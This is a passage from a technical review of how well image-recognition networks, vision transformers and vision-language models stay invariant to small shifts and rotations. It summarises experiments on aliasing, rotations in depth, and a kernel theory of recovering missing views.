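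Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found that learned translation invariance can transfer to new objects. They trained a VGG-16 on handwritten letters placed all over a large black canvas, then on digits shown in only one place. The network recognised 96.8% of the digits across the whole canvas. A network trained from scratch on letters in one place scored about 5% on letters across the canvas, close to chance. However, further training in one location sometimes damaged the learned invariance, especially with more complex objects.

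These results count against the broad claim that networks learn nothing general about position from augmentation. They don't contradict the one-pixel results, because both experiments mainly measured accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Gunasekar's objection also doesn't apply to the crop protocol, in which Azulay and Weiss still found that many answers changed on atypical images.

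### Changing how networks downsample

Zhang's remedy keeps max-pooling but adds a blur between its two steps. The network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then discards some of the positions. For the row of zeros and ones, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The values still differ, but both rows now add up to 3.

On CIFAR-10, a VGG network with neither blur nor augmentation gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. Augmentation alone raised this to 96.6%, the strongest blur alone to 98.1%, and both together to 98.8%. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where blur raised ResNet-50's agreement between shifted copies by up to 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blur removes information. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs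 with black borders, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers. With ordinary crops, it changed up to 20% of answers on the least typical images.

More augmentation is unlikely to close this gap by itself. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) points out that some downsampling layers in ResNets have filters only one position wide. These filters cannot average neighbouring positions, so training cannot turn them into blur filters. The researchers added fixed blur filters at key points, especially where the network could not learn its own. Combined with augmentation, this brought ResNet-50 to 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet and improved results on all 15 distortions in ImageNet-C.

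A network that never downsamples avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and its answers never changed under shifts, even for images of a size it had not trained on. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a matching network with downsampling. But its later layers have far more to compute, because downsampling by keeping every second position in both directions would leave only a quarter of the positions. Azulay and Weiss did not consider this approach feasible for large images.

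Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to get exact invariance with less computation. A layer that keeps every second position in both directions can keep any one of four grids. Ordinary networks always keep the same one, so a one-pixel shift puts different values on it. Chaman and Dokmanić's networks instead keep the grid with the largest sum of squared values. A shift only changes which grid that is, so the same values reach the next layer, and a ReLU then affects them in the same way.

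With this change, a ResNet-18 gave the same label to all shifted copies of its CIFAR-10 test images, and its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. Its answers were stable even before training. But these were circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the picture on one side return on the other. When a camera moves, new content enters the picture. With shifts like these and ordinary padding at the edges, the network gave the same answer 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

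### Vision transformers and other newer networks

Vision transformers are also sensitive to small shifts. They cut a picture into patches, which is a form of downsampling, often by a factor of 16 in a single step, and a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Many also add a code for each patch's position. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned a transformer that includes some convolutions. They removed the position codes and filtered out fine detail wherever aliasing could arise. Under random circular shifts, the redesigned model gave the same answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the original, with almost the same accuracy (81.8% against 82.0%). It also did better than the other transformers they tested when shifts brought in new content at the edges. However, training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight processors.

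In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several newer networks with realistic one-pixel shifts. They moved a crop within a slightly larger photograph, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object always stayed in view. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on a large unlabeled collection. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be exactly invariant to circular shifts. The table gives the percentage of images for which the result changed.

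| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 + crop selection | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% comes from the last column. For each image, the researchers used the network's features to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures from the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift led to a different picture. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the label stays the same, since many pictures of golf balls, for example, may be almost equally similar to the original. The result matters for systems that search for images or build on a network's features. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label in only 2.4% of cases,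 so the headline figure does not mean that it mislabels 40% of shifted photographs.

The crop selection in the last row is Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, and it requires no retraining. A simple fixed formula scores every possible smaller crop of the picture, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. When the picture shifts, the winning crop usually shifts with it, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. This fails only if the best crop lies near the edge. For a picture n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of images whose result cannot change is at least

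((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

if the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91%. The smaller crop lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

Small shifts also affect chat models that answer questions about images. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but changed to "no" when they moved the picture two pixels to the left. They then tested several models with circular sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. For five openly available models, at least one shift changed the answer on 11% to 24% of images. The figures were 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though any single shift changed only 7% or 8% of their answers. Both models are now old, and current ones may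 behave differently.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but small model. Its answer changed in 6.2% of shifts, and at least once for 16.8% of images. Shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

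## Rotations left out of training

A shift moves an object within the picture, but a rotation can also change which parts of the object are visible. An object can turn about three axes. If it turns about the line between itself and the camera, the result is an in-plane rotation, and the picture turns like a photograph lying on a table. With the centre of the picture as the origin, a turn by an angle θ moves the pixel at (u, v) to

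(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ).

An in-plane rotation brings nothing new into view and removes only the corners that leave the frame, so a program can make every such rotation from a single photograph.

A rotation about any axis other than the camera's line of sight is wholly or partly a rotation in depth. As a car turns from front to side, its headlights disappear from view and its doors appear. No formula for moving pixels can produce the side view from the front view, because the front view doesn't show the doors. To recognise the car from the side, a network must use what it has learned from other cars or from other views of this one.

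Some experiments on rotation leave out a range of angles for every object, while others show only certain objects at those angles.

### Errors at angles inside the training range

Networks make mistakes even at angles they have trained on. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They measured accuracy at one random angle per image and in the worst case, where an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 31 angles tried. The table shows accuracy in percent.

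| Images and training | Upright | Random rotation | Worst of 31 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 91.1 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.7 | 61.1 |

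On CIFAR-10, augmentation over the same 30-degree range recovered most of the accuracy lost to random rotations. On ImageNet, it recovered only 1.4 points and lowered accuracy on upright images by ten points. "Worst of ten" training worked better. It draws ten random rotations and shifts of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so training takes about six times as long.

Combining rotations with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width lowered the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy to 31.4% on ImageNet and 2.8% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also fell when a black border kept the whole picture in view, so lost corners do not explain these errors. The angles at which a network failed on a given image often did not form a continuous range, so success at two angles does not guarantee success between them.

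### Fifty objects, some seen from every side

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested in-plane rotations and rotations in depth together. They rendered pictures of 50 model airplanes, 50 cars, and 50 asymmetric figures like those psychologists use to study mental rotation. In most experiments, a network learned to tell apart the 50 objects of one kind, such as the 50 airplanes, so chance accuracy was 2%.

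Between 10 and 40 of the objects were "fully seen", meaning the training pictures showed them at all orientations. The rest were "partially seen". Their training pictures covered all rotations about one axis but stayed within about 14 degrees of a fixed angle about the other two. This band of orientations contains about half a percent of all combinations of the three angles. The researchers tried four different bands.

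Every training set had 200,000 pictures, 4,000 per object, regardless of how many objects were fully seen. The researchers trained four architectures from scratch: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer, and CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain. They repeated each experiment five times, each time with a new random choice of fully seen objects. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on new pictures that showed an object at orientations included in the training set for that object.

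The main test showed the networks partially seen objects at the orientations missing from those objects' training pictures. The networks had seen other objects at all of these orientations, so the test measured whether that training carried over to objects they had seen in only one narrow band of orientations.

The networks could partly generalize to the orientations left out of training. Average accuracy at those orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, for every band and every kind of object. This held even when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the partially seen ones were the asymmetric figures, or the reverse. Repeating the experiments with half as many pictures gave the same pattern, as did starting from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet.

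The average combines orientations with very different accuracy. Cooper and colleagues divided the three-dimensional range of orientations into small cells and measured accuracy in each. Accuracy was highest next to the training band. It was also well above the rest at orientations where the object looked like an in-plane rotation of a picture in the band, even when it was far from upright. The networks mostly failed at the other orientations.

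### Predicting where a network will succeed

To test this description, Cooper and colleagues turned it into a formula that scores every orientation θ from three quantities. Any two orientations differ by a single turn through an angle φ about an axis e, where e is an arrow of length 1. In the formula, s is an orientation in the training band, and c is an arrow of length 1 along the camera's line of sight.

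The small-angle score measures how close θ lies to the nearest orientation in the band:

A(θ) = max over s of (1 − φ/180°).

If the nearest training orientation is 45 degrees away, A is 0.75.

The in-plane score measures how closely the axis of the turn lines up with the camera:

E(θ) = max over s of |c · e|.

This score is 1 if the object has rotated like a flat picture and 0 if the rotation axis is at right angles to the line of sight. An axis 20 degrees from the line of sight gives 0.94. The size of the rotation has no effect, so a picture turned upside down scores as high as one tilted by ten degrees.

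The silhouette scores, S_A and S_E, use the same two formulas, but with every orientation in the band rotated 180 degrees about one fixed axis. They cover cases where an object has nearly the same outline from opposite sides, such as an airplane seen from above and below.

The prediction is the sum

f(θ) = σ(A) + σ(E) + σ(S_A) + σ(S_E), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(a − x^c))).

Each σ is an S-shaped curve with its own values of a, b and c, so a score can have little effect up to some level and a large effect beyond it. Here c is an ordinary number, unrelated to the camera arrow.

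With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition. Random predictions, and predictions based only on whether an orientation lay in the training band, correlated very weakly with measured accuracy. But the researchers chose the twelve curve settings to maximise this same correlation, so the result shows that the formula describes this pattern well but is weaker evidence that it would predict a new one. Correlation also ignores the overall level of accuracy, so a network could match the predicted pattern closely and still be wrong most of the time.

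As the number of fully seen objects grew, the in-plane score alone predicted accuracy better and the small-angle score alone predicted it worse. The additional success therefore came mainly from in-plane rotations. The small-angle score remained the best single predictor for the asymmetric figures, while the in-plane score was better for airplanes and cars. Silhouettes mattered in special cases, such as when a network that had seen an airplane only from the front recognised it from behind.

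Cooper and colleagues used the formula to classify the missing orientations as "generalizable" or "non-generalizable". Accuracy was always well above chance in the first group and at or below chance in the second. Some difference was bound to appear, because they had fitted the formula to the networks' accuracy. The gap is still strikingly large, given that the networks recognised fully seen objects almost perfectly at the same orientations.

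Scores probably fell below chance because of the experiment's design. Only fully seen objects appeared at the missing orientations during training, so training favored labeling any view at those orientations as one of those objects.

### What individual units respond to

Cooper and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the networks. They examined the units in the second-to-last layer, each of which computes one feature. For a given object, they compared a unit's average response at the trained orientations, r₁, with its average response at a group of missing orientations, r₂:

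invariance = 1 − |r₂ − r₁| / (r₂ + r₁).

A unit that responds at 0.8 to one group and 0.6 to the other scores 0.86, and one that responds to only one group scores 0. No response to either group would also look like perfect invariance, so the researchers counted only cases where both responses were among the strongest 5% overall.

For partially seen objects, invariance was higher at the generalizable orientations, and accuracy rose with invariance. Their invariance also closely followed that of fully seen objects, and the two differed by no more than about 0.1 in most experiments.

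They propose that training on a fully seen airplane produces units that respond to some feature, such as the shape of an engine, at many orientations. If a partially seen airplane has a similar feature, the same units respond to it and keep responding when that airplane turns, so the invariance carries over. This fits the observation that training on a larger number of fully seen objects helps, since a larger set is more likely to include the right features. The evidence is correlational, though. A more direct test would be to switch off the shared units and check whether accuracy at the missing orientations collapses.

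At the non-generalizable orientations, the networks recognised fully seen objects almost perfectly but had low invariance even for these objects. They had apparently learned different features for different sides of an object and attached the same name to all of them. This may explain why so little carries over to partially seen objects rotated in depth, since no training picture had connected their hidden sides to their names.

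Researchers do not yet know why networks develop invariance for in-plane rotations but not for others. Cooper and colleagues speculate that the difficulty is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another. They argue that the pictures cannot be the problem, since the networks could tell all 50 objects apart at any orientation included in their training. That result shows that the views differ between objects, but not that anyone could work out what a particular airplane looks like from below after seeing it only from the front. Some of the failures may therefore be unavoidable. The researchers point out that people and other primates recognise objects after other kinds of rotation too, but they did not test people on these pictures.

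### New pairings of object and viewpoint

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) found more success with rotations in depth. Its pictures were arranged in grids, with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. One grid used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions. Another used rendered street scenes with five car models, seen from directions between front and side in five steps of 18 degrees.

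They held out one cell from each row and column, so each car lacked a different viewpoint. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of pictures at 3,400 for the cars and 70,000 for the toys. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

Accuracy on the held-out pairings rose substantially as training covered more pairings, even though there were fewer pictures of each. Accuracy fell somewhat on the pairings used in training, where the task had become more varied. A developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would therefore have preferred the less varied training set.

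Madan and colleagues found that adding cells improved performance even when they started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones and added more and more distant ones. Variety therefore helped for some reason other than bringing in closer viewpoints. Accuracy also increased with the variety of the training set when they tested the networks on views between side and back, which were absent from training for every car.

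Networks trained only to name the car or only to report the viewpoint did much better on held-out pairings of the two than networks that learned both tasks with shared layers. Size was not the reason, since a pair of separate networks outperformed a shared one with eight times as many units. A network that only names the car can discard information about the viewpoint, which a shared network must keep in order to report it. An ordinary classifier also only names objects, so the results for separate networks are the relevant ones for it.

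The researchers measured this separation in the final convolutional layer. For a unit that distinguishes cars, they combined two scores:

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance).

Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average response to its preferred car and b is its average response to the others. Invariance is one minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest responses to the preferred car across viewpoints. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, selectivity is 0.6. If the response to the preferred car varies between 0.7 and 0.9, invariance is 0.8, and specialisation is about 0.69. Specialisation and accuracy on held-out pairings both rose with the number of training pairings, and both were higher in separate networks.

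A car seen from a new direction has turned in depth, as in Cooper and colleagues' tests, but Madan and colleagues' network had seen more of the test object, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. With the most varied training set, it had seen each of the five cars from the other four directions, and the missing view was only 18 degrees from its neighbours. Cooper and colleagues' networks had seen a partially seen airplane only from one narrow band of views and had to identify it among 50. Even the control for distance included the nearest viewpoints from the start. Both experiments are consistent with networks being able to generalize across moderate gaps between views of the same object but not to infer what a side they have never seen looks like.

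### The range and spacing of training angles

Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, measured how a network performs on images rotated in-plane beyond the angles used in augmentation. They were testing their own architecture, but their baseline was an ordinary network, Vision Mamba, which processes the patches of an image as a sequence. They trained it on ImageNet three times with RandAugment, which rotated images by up to about 60 degrees in either direction, and tested it at every 15 degrees around the circle.

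The network's accuracy averaged 71.3% at angles within the training range and 52.9% beyond it. Chance was 0.1%, so the network kept most of its ability even on sideways and upside-down photographs. Accuracy hardly depended on how far beyond the range the angle lay, averaging 53.7% within 15 degrees of a quarter turn and 52.3% between 120 and 240 degrees.

These figures do not show how much the augmentation contributed, because the experiment did not include a network trained without rotations. ImageNet already contains objects photographed at many angles, and some of these objects, such as a ball or a plate seen from above, look much the same when rotated.

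A smaller experiment by Li and Cheng used handwritten digits, which are nearly always upright. They trained a vision transformer on rotations of up to 60 degrees and left-right flips. It scored 94.0% on upright digits but only 37.6% on the hardest of 13 test transformations, which included rotations around the full circle and a vertical flip. Confusing 6 with 9 cannot explain a loss of more than 50 points, because they make up only about a fifth of the test set.

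The spacing of training angles may matter as well as their range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* using diffusion models that draw an arrow at a requested angle. Image generation differs importantly from recognition here because the model receives the angle as an input and must reproduce it, while a classifier receives a rotated picture and must ignore the angle.

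The researchers trained models on different sets of angles, then asked them to draw an arrow at every whole degree outside the training range. A drawing counted as correct if the arrow was within 5 degrees of the requested angle. The last column gives the average error halfway between neighbouring training angles.

| Training range | Step | Correct outside the range (%) | Error between training angles |
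|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to 329° | 1° | 100.0 | 0.5° |
| 30° to 300° | 30° | 11.2 | 10.6° |
| 45° to 315° | 1° | 68.0 | 0.5° |
| 45° to 285° | 30° | 14.7 | 2.6° |
| 90° to 269° | 1° | 45.9 | 0.5° |
| 90° to 255° | 15° | 22.8 | 2.4° |
| 90° to 240° | 30° | 8.2 | 3.1° |

On rotations left out of training, models trained at every degree did far better than those trained at every 30 degrees, although all of them drew their training angles correctly. The comparison slightly favors the one-degree models, because the coarser training sets end earlier and leave a wider gap. When the test is restricted to angles within 10 degrees of the training range, which removes that problem, the 30-degree model whose range starts at 45 degrees was correct 70.5% of the time, and the one-degree models averaged 99.2%.

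The 68.0% is an average over ten models that differed only in their random seed, and every other row comes from a single model. All ten drew every training angle correctly. Outside the training range, four scored at least 99.9%, while the other six scored between 32% and 63%. Three of those six failed badly near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from training, and one drew X-shaped blobs there instead of arrows. The ten models varied far more outside that range than the ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues did on pixelated images.

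This variation makes the effect of a narrower range hard to judge. The model trained on only half the circle scored 45.9%, but it was tested on angles up to 90 degrees from the nearest training angle, compared with 45 degrees for the ten main models. On angles within 45 degrees of its training range, it scored 73.3%, similar to the main models. So a narrow range may not reduce how far beyond its training angles a model can generalize, though it does leave more angles beyond that distance.

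Neither more pictures nor a larger model helped reliably. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no difference beyond the variation between seeds, and a model with about 14 times as many parameters averaged 62.0%. How the angle was encoded mattered more. The main models received its sine and cosine, which barely change between 359 and 0 degrees. Two other common encodings lowered the average to 26.6% and 38.1%.

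Sethi and colleagues also found a result similar to Madan and colleagues', using combinations of colour and shape. For a fixed number of training pictures, models did better on unseen combinations when they were trained on more combinations with fewer pictures of each.

There is less evidence on how the spacing of training rotations affects recognition. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tests networks that classify objects from 3D point clouds. Training used rotations at steps of 30 degrees, each varied by up to 8 degrees either way, which left gaps of about 14 degrees. The benchmark's accuracy gap was practically the same at the 12 trained steps (0.103) as at 24 untrained angles between them (0.101). The paper describes this as genuine interpolation. However, the 36 test angles were 10 degrees apart, so each untrained one was only about 2 degrees from an angle that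 training could produce. The result is therefore weak evidence about gaps as wide as those in the arrow experiment.

### Which unseen rotations cause failure

Networks usually lose only part of their accuracy on in-plane rotations left out of training. Vision Mamba lost about 18 points beyond its training range. Cooper and colleagues' networks generalized to new in-plane rotations of objects they had seen only in a narrow range of orientations, and they generalized better when more of the other objects had been seen at every orientation. The loss can be much larger when the training images vary little, as with upright digits.

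Whether a network recognises an object rotated in depth depends mainly on how many sides of that object it saw in training. Madan and colleagues' networks could handle a missing view if they had seen the object from neighbouring directions. When they had seen only a narrow band of views, their accuracy fell to chance, even if they had seen other objects from every side. These were fairly small networks trained on toys and rendered objects, but Cooper and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on millions of images also struggle with objects in unfamiliar orientations.

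Handcrafted augmentation can help with only one of these problems. When Cooper and colleagues added random in-plane rotations of all the training pictures, the networks became highly accurate at orientations where they had already shown some success, but stayed at or below chance at the others, because rotating a picture of an airplane's nose never shows its tail.

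## Why an invariance learned on some objects may not spread to others

In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, networks that had seen more airplanes from every side were better at recognising the remaining airplanes at new in-plane rotations. Perin and Deny ran a simpler test of this kind on handwritten digits in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024), and their networks did badly.

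In one experiment, researchers turned every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to eight evenly spaced angles. They trained networks on nine of the ten digits at all eight angles and on the tenth, for example the 5, at every angle except upright. They then tested whether the networks could recognise upright 5s. A plain network without convolutions, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on new images at familiar angles as on their training images, but considerably worse on the missing view. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help, but using more angles did, and with enough of them the networks recognised the missing view.

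The missing view might have become easier to recognize only because smaller steps between angles put it closer to views of the same digit in the training set. Perin and Deny developed a theory that supports this explanation. The other possibility is that the networks learned from the other nine digits that rotation does not change what a digit is.

### A wide network as a measure of similarity

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, returns 1 for identical images and values closer to 0 the more their pixels differ. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image x from its similarity to each training image xᵢ:

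f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

It chooses the weights αᵢ so that f returns the correct label for every training image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

Very wide networks behave in almost the same way. They have so many weights that each one has to change only slightly to fit the training data, and for such small changes, the output changes nearly in proportion to the weights. Two images then count as similar if a weight change that alters the output for one also alters the output for the other. In the limit of infinite width, this similarity depends only on the network's design and stays fixed during training.

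Training such a network on fully rotated 3s and 7s can therefore change the weights αᵢ, but not how similar an upright 5 is to a sideways one.

### The condition for recovering a missing view

Perin and Deny's basic case has two objects, A and B, each shown at N rotations. They arrange the 2N images in a circle that alternates between A and B, and assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are. Let c_j be the similarity of images j places apart. The Fourier transform then splits the table of similarities into 2N wave patterns with strengths

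λ_k = Σⱼ c_j cos(2πjk/2N), with j running from 0 to 2N − 1.

The fastest pattern, with strength λ_N, changes sign at every step around the circle, just as the labels do. If one image is missing from training, the error of kernel regression on it is

ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ_k over all k).

For a missing image with label +1, the prediction is 1 − ε, so the network classifies it correctly if ε is below 1.

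To derive the formula, let K be the full table of similarities and y the list of all 2N labels. Kernel regression predicts the missing label that minimizes yᵀK⁻¹y. If y equals the true labels except for an error of ε at the missing image, the minimum occurs when ε equals that image's entry in K⁻¹y_true divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹. Because the true labels are the fastest pattern, K⁻¹ divides them by λ_N, which gives the numerator. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of 1/λ_k, which gives the denominator.

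For example, take four quarter turns of each object and leave out the upright view of A. Suppose each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, *a* to the same object a quarter turn away, 0 to the same object a half turn away, and 0.2 to every view of the other object. The table applies the formula to two values of *a*.

| Quantity | a = 0.4 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₀ = 1.8 + 2a | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| λ₁, λ₃, λ₅ and λ₇ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
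| λ₂ and λ₆ = 1 − 2a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| λ₄ = 0.2 + 2a | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of 1/λ | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Error ε | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Prediction for the missing view, 1 − ε | 0.48 | −1.11 |

If neighbouring rotations of A are more similar to each other (0.4) than A is to B (0.2), the prediction is positive and the network classifies the missing upright view as A. If the similarity between neighbouring rotations is only 0.1, the prediction is negative and the network misclassifies that view as B.

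The weighted sum gives the same answers. For a = 0.4, fitting the seven training labels gives a weight of 1.56 to each sideways view of A and −0.96 to each view of B. The upside-down A has no similarity to the missing view, so it adds nothing to the sum. The prediction is 2 × 0.4 × 1.56 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.48. For a = 0.1, the weights are 2.37 and −1.97, and the sum is −1.11.

Seeing B at every rotation does not help with A in this example, because each view of B only adds to the evidence for B. In the failing case, training on one view of B instead of four would have given a prediction of −0.10, which is still wrong, but only slightly. The views of B also outnumber the two neighbouring views of A, so a must reach about 0.29, rather than 0.2, before the network gets the missing view right.

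### Tests on digits and trained networks

Real digits do not fit the assumptions exactly, because the rotations of a 4 and a 7 do not alternate neatly. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarities of all pairs the same number of places apart. Even with this approximation, the formula closely tracked the exact error of kernel regression on pairs of digits at eight rotations. It also roughly matched the error of networks of ordinary width trained in the usual way.

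For networks without convolutions, the two parts of the formula correspond to simple distances between images. λ_N rises with the distance between the two digits' average images, each taken over all rotations. The average of 1/λ rises as the rotated copies of a digit get closer together. A missing view is therefore easiest to recover when the two digits look different and rotation changes them little, as with a nearly round 0.

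The researchers then extended the theory to all ten digits, with 13 images of each, by combining the predicted errors for pairs of images. The predicted accuracy on missing views rose gradually with the number of angles, as did a trained network's accuracy. Neither showed the sudden jump that might be expected if a network had learned a general rule about rotation.

A convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, by contrast, treats an image and its shifted copy as identical if the shifts are circular and the network does no downsampling. Some λ values are then zero, so the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error is zero. In Perin and Deny's test, the network recovered missing shifts perfectly.

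The network with pooling also made very small errors on rotations missing from its training data, although its design is not invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns, which pooling can match wherever they occur. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their design does not include. The pooling result suggests that this limitation sometimes has only mild effects in practice, since a standard design can recover many missing rotations without learning the symmetry.

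### Classes with few examples

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* tests whether networks apply an invariance learned on large classes to small ones, which show less variety. The researchers used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. In three separate versions, they rotated the characters, changed the brightness of the background, or made the strokes thicker or thinner. Each training image received one random change that stayed the same throughout training, unlike in ordinary augmentation. The largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had five.

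They measured invariance by how much a random change to an image x alters the network's class probabilities p:

eKLD = E[KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))], where x′ is a randomly changed copy of x.

Here KL compares the two sets of probabilities directly, whereas AugMix's consistency term compares each set with their average. A value of 0 means the probabilities do not change. For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing images from small classes more often reduced the difference but did not remove it, since repeating five rotated characters adds no new rotations.

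To test whether the result arose because small classes contain fewer different characters, the researchers gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of changed copies. The pattern remained, so most of the effect came from the variety of changes seen in each class. The comparison shows that transfer between classes was incomplete, but it does not measure how much of the invariance on small classes came from the large ones.

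To remedy this, they trained an image generator on the whole collection, without class labels, to imitate the changes found in its images, and used the output as augmentation, mainly for the small classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, with every class counted equally. All the networks were shown small classes more often in the later part of training. The last column is for networks augmented with the true change, which is known only for the characters.

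| Collection | No generator | With generator | With the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 | – |

The generator could apply changes learned mostly from large classes to the smallest ones, so the training images contained enough information for transfer, but the classifiers had not used it. For background brightness, the generator's changes even worked better than the true change, perhaps because the generator had also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

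The method has limits. The researchers did not use it for rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned rotation. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 classes. When applied to classes of every size, it could reduce accuracy on the large ones. With the training loss used in the table, the handcrafted RandAugment did better on both CIFAR-10 (78.8%) and CIFAR-100 (45.5%).

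### Variation already present in photographs

ImageNet's classes also differ in the kinds of variation they show, even without augmentation. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* compares ResNet-18 and a vision transformer before and after training on ImageNet. It measures how far a transformation moves an image's features, relative to the distance between the features of two random images.

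Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and lighting, but less invariant to rotation. Adding standard crops and flips increased invariance to shifts only slightly and had little or mixed effect on invariance to other transformations. Network design also mattered less than might be expected. The vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, even before training.

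The researchers conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training photographs, but their evidence is indirect because they did not vary the photographs. Instead, they looked for transformations that make one image of a class more similar to another image of the same class. The best single transformation for all classes increased similarity by only 0.02% on average, while choosing the best one for each class increased it by 3.4%. Training tended to increase invariance to the transformations that worked well in this search.

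For fabrics such as velvet and wool, rotation was among the best transformations, probably because cloth has no natural upright position. ImageNet therefore partly resembles Perin and Deny's experiment, because it shows some classes at many angles and others mostly upright. Training on it does little to make a network treat rotation the same way for every class.

### Why more fully seen objects helped in other experiments

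Perin and Deny's theory doesn't explain why Cooper and colleagues' networks improved as the number of fully seen objects grew. In the theory's ten-digit version, a view missing from training counts as recognised only if it is classified correctly in a separate comparison with every other class. Adding another fully seen class just adds another comparison, so it can never help.

Zaidi and colleagues also found that the more categories whose training images they transformed, the better the networks recognized transformed images of the other categories. Accuracy rose a lot for blur and similar filters but only by a few percent for quarter and half turns. On a collection of faces, accuracy kept rising steadily, while on ImageNet each further category added less. The researchers suggest that invariance spreads more easily among categories that look alike.

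Part of this increase could have a simpler cause. When only a few categories were blurred in training, the networks recognised blurred images of those categories almost perfectly, apparently because the blur itself was a clue to the category. They also tended to mistake blurred images of other categories for those few. Blur becomes a weaker clue as more categories are blurred in training, so these mistakes should become rarer even if the network learns no general invariance. But Zaidi and colleagues also found that individual units became more invariant, so the weaker clue is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

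The kind of rotation does not explain the conflict either, because Perin and Deny used in-plane rotations, the kind for which invariance spread best between objects in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. Finite width does not explain it by itself, since Perin and Deny found the same failure in ordinary finite-width networks.

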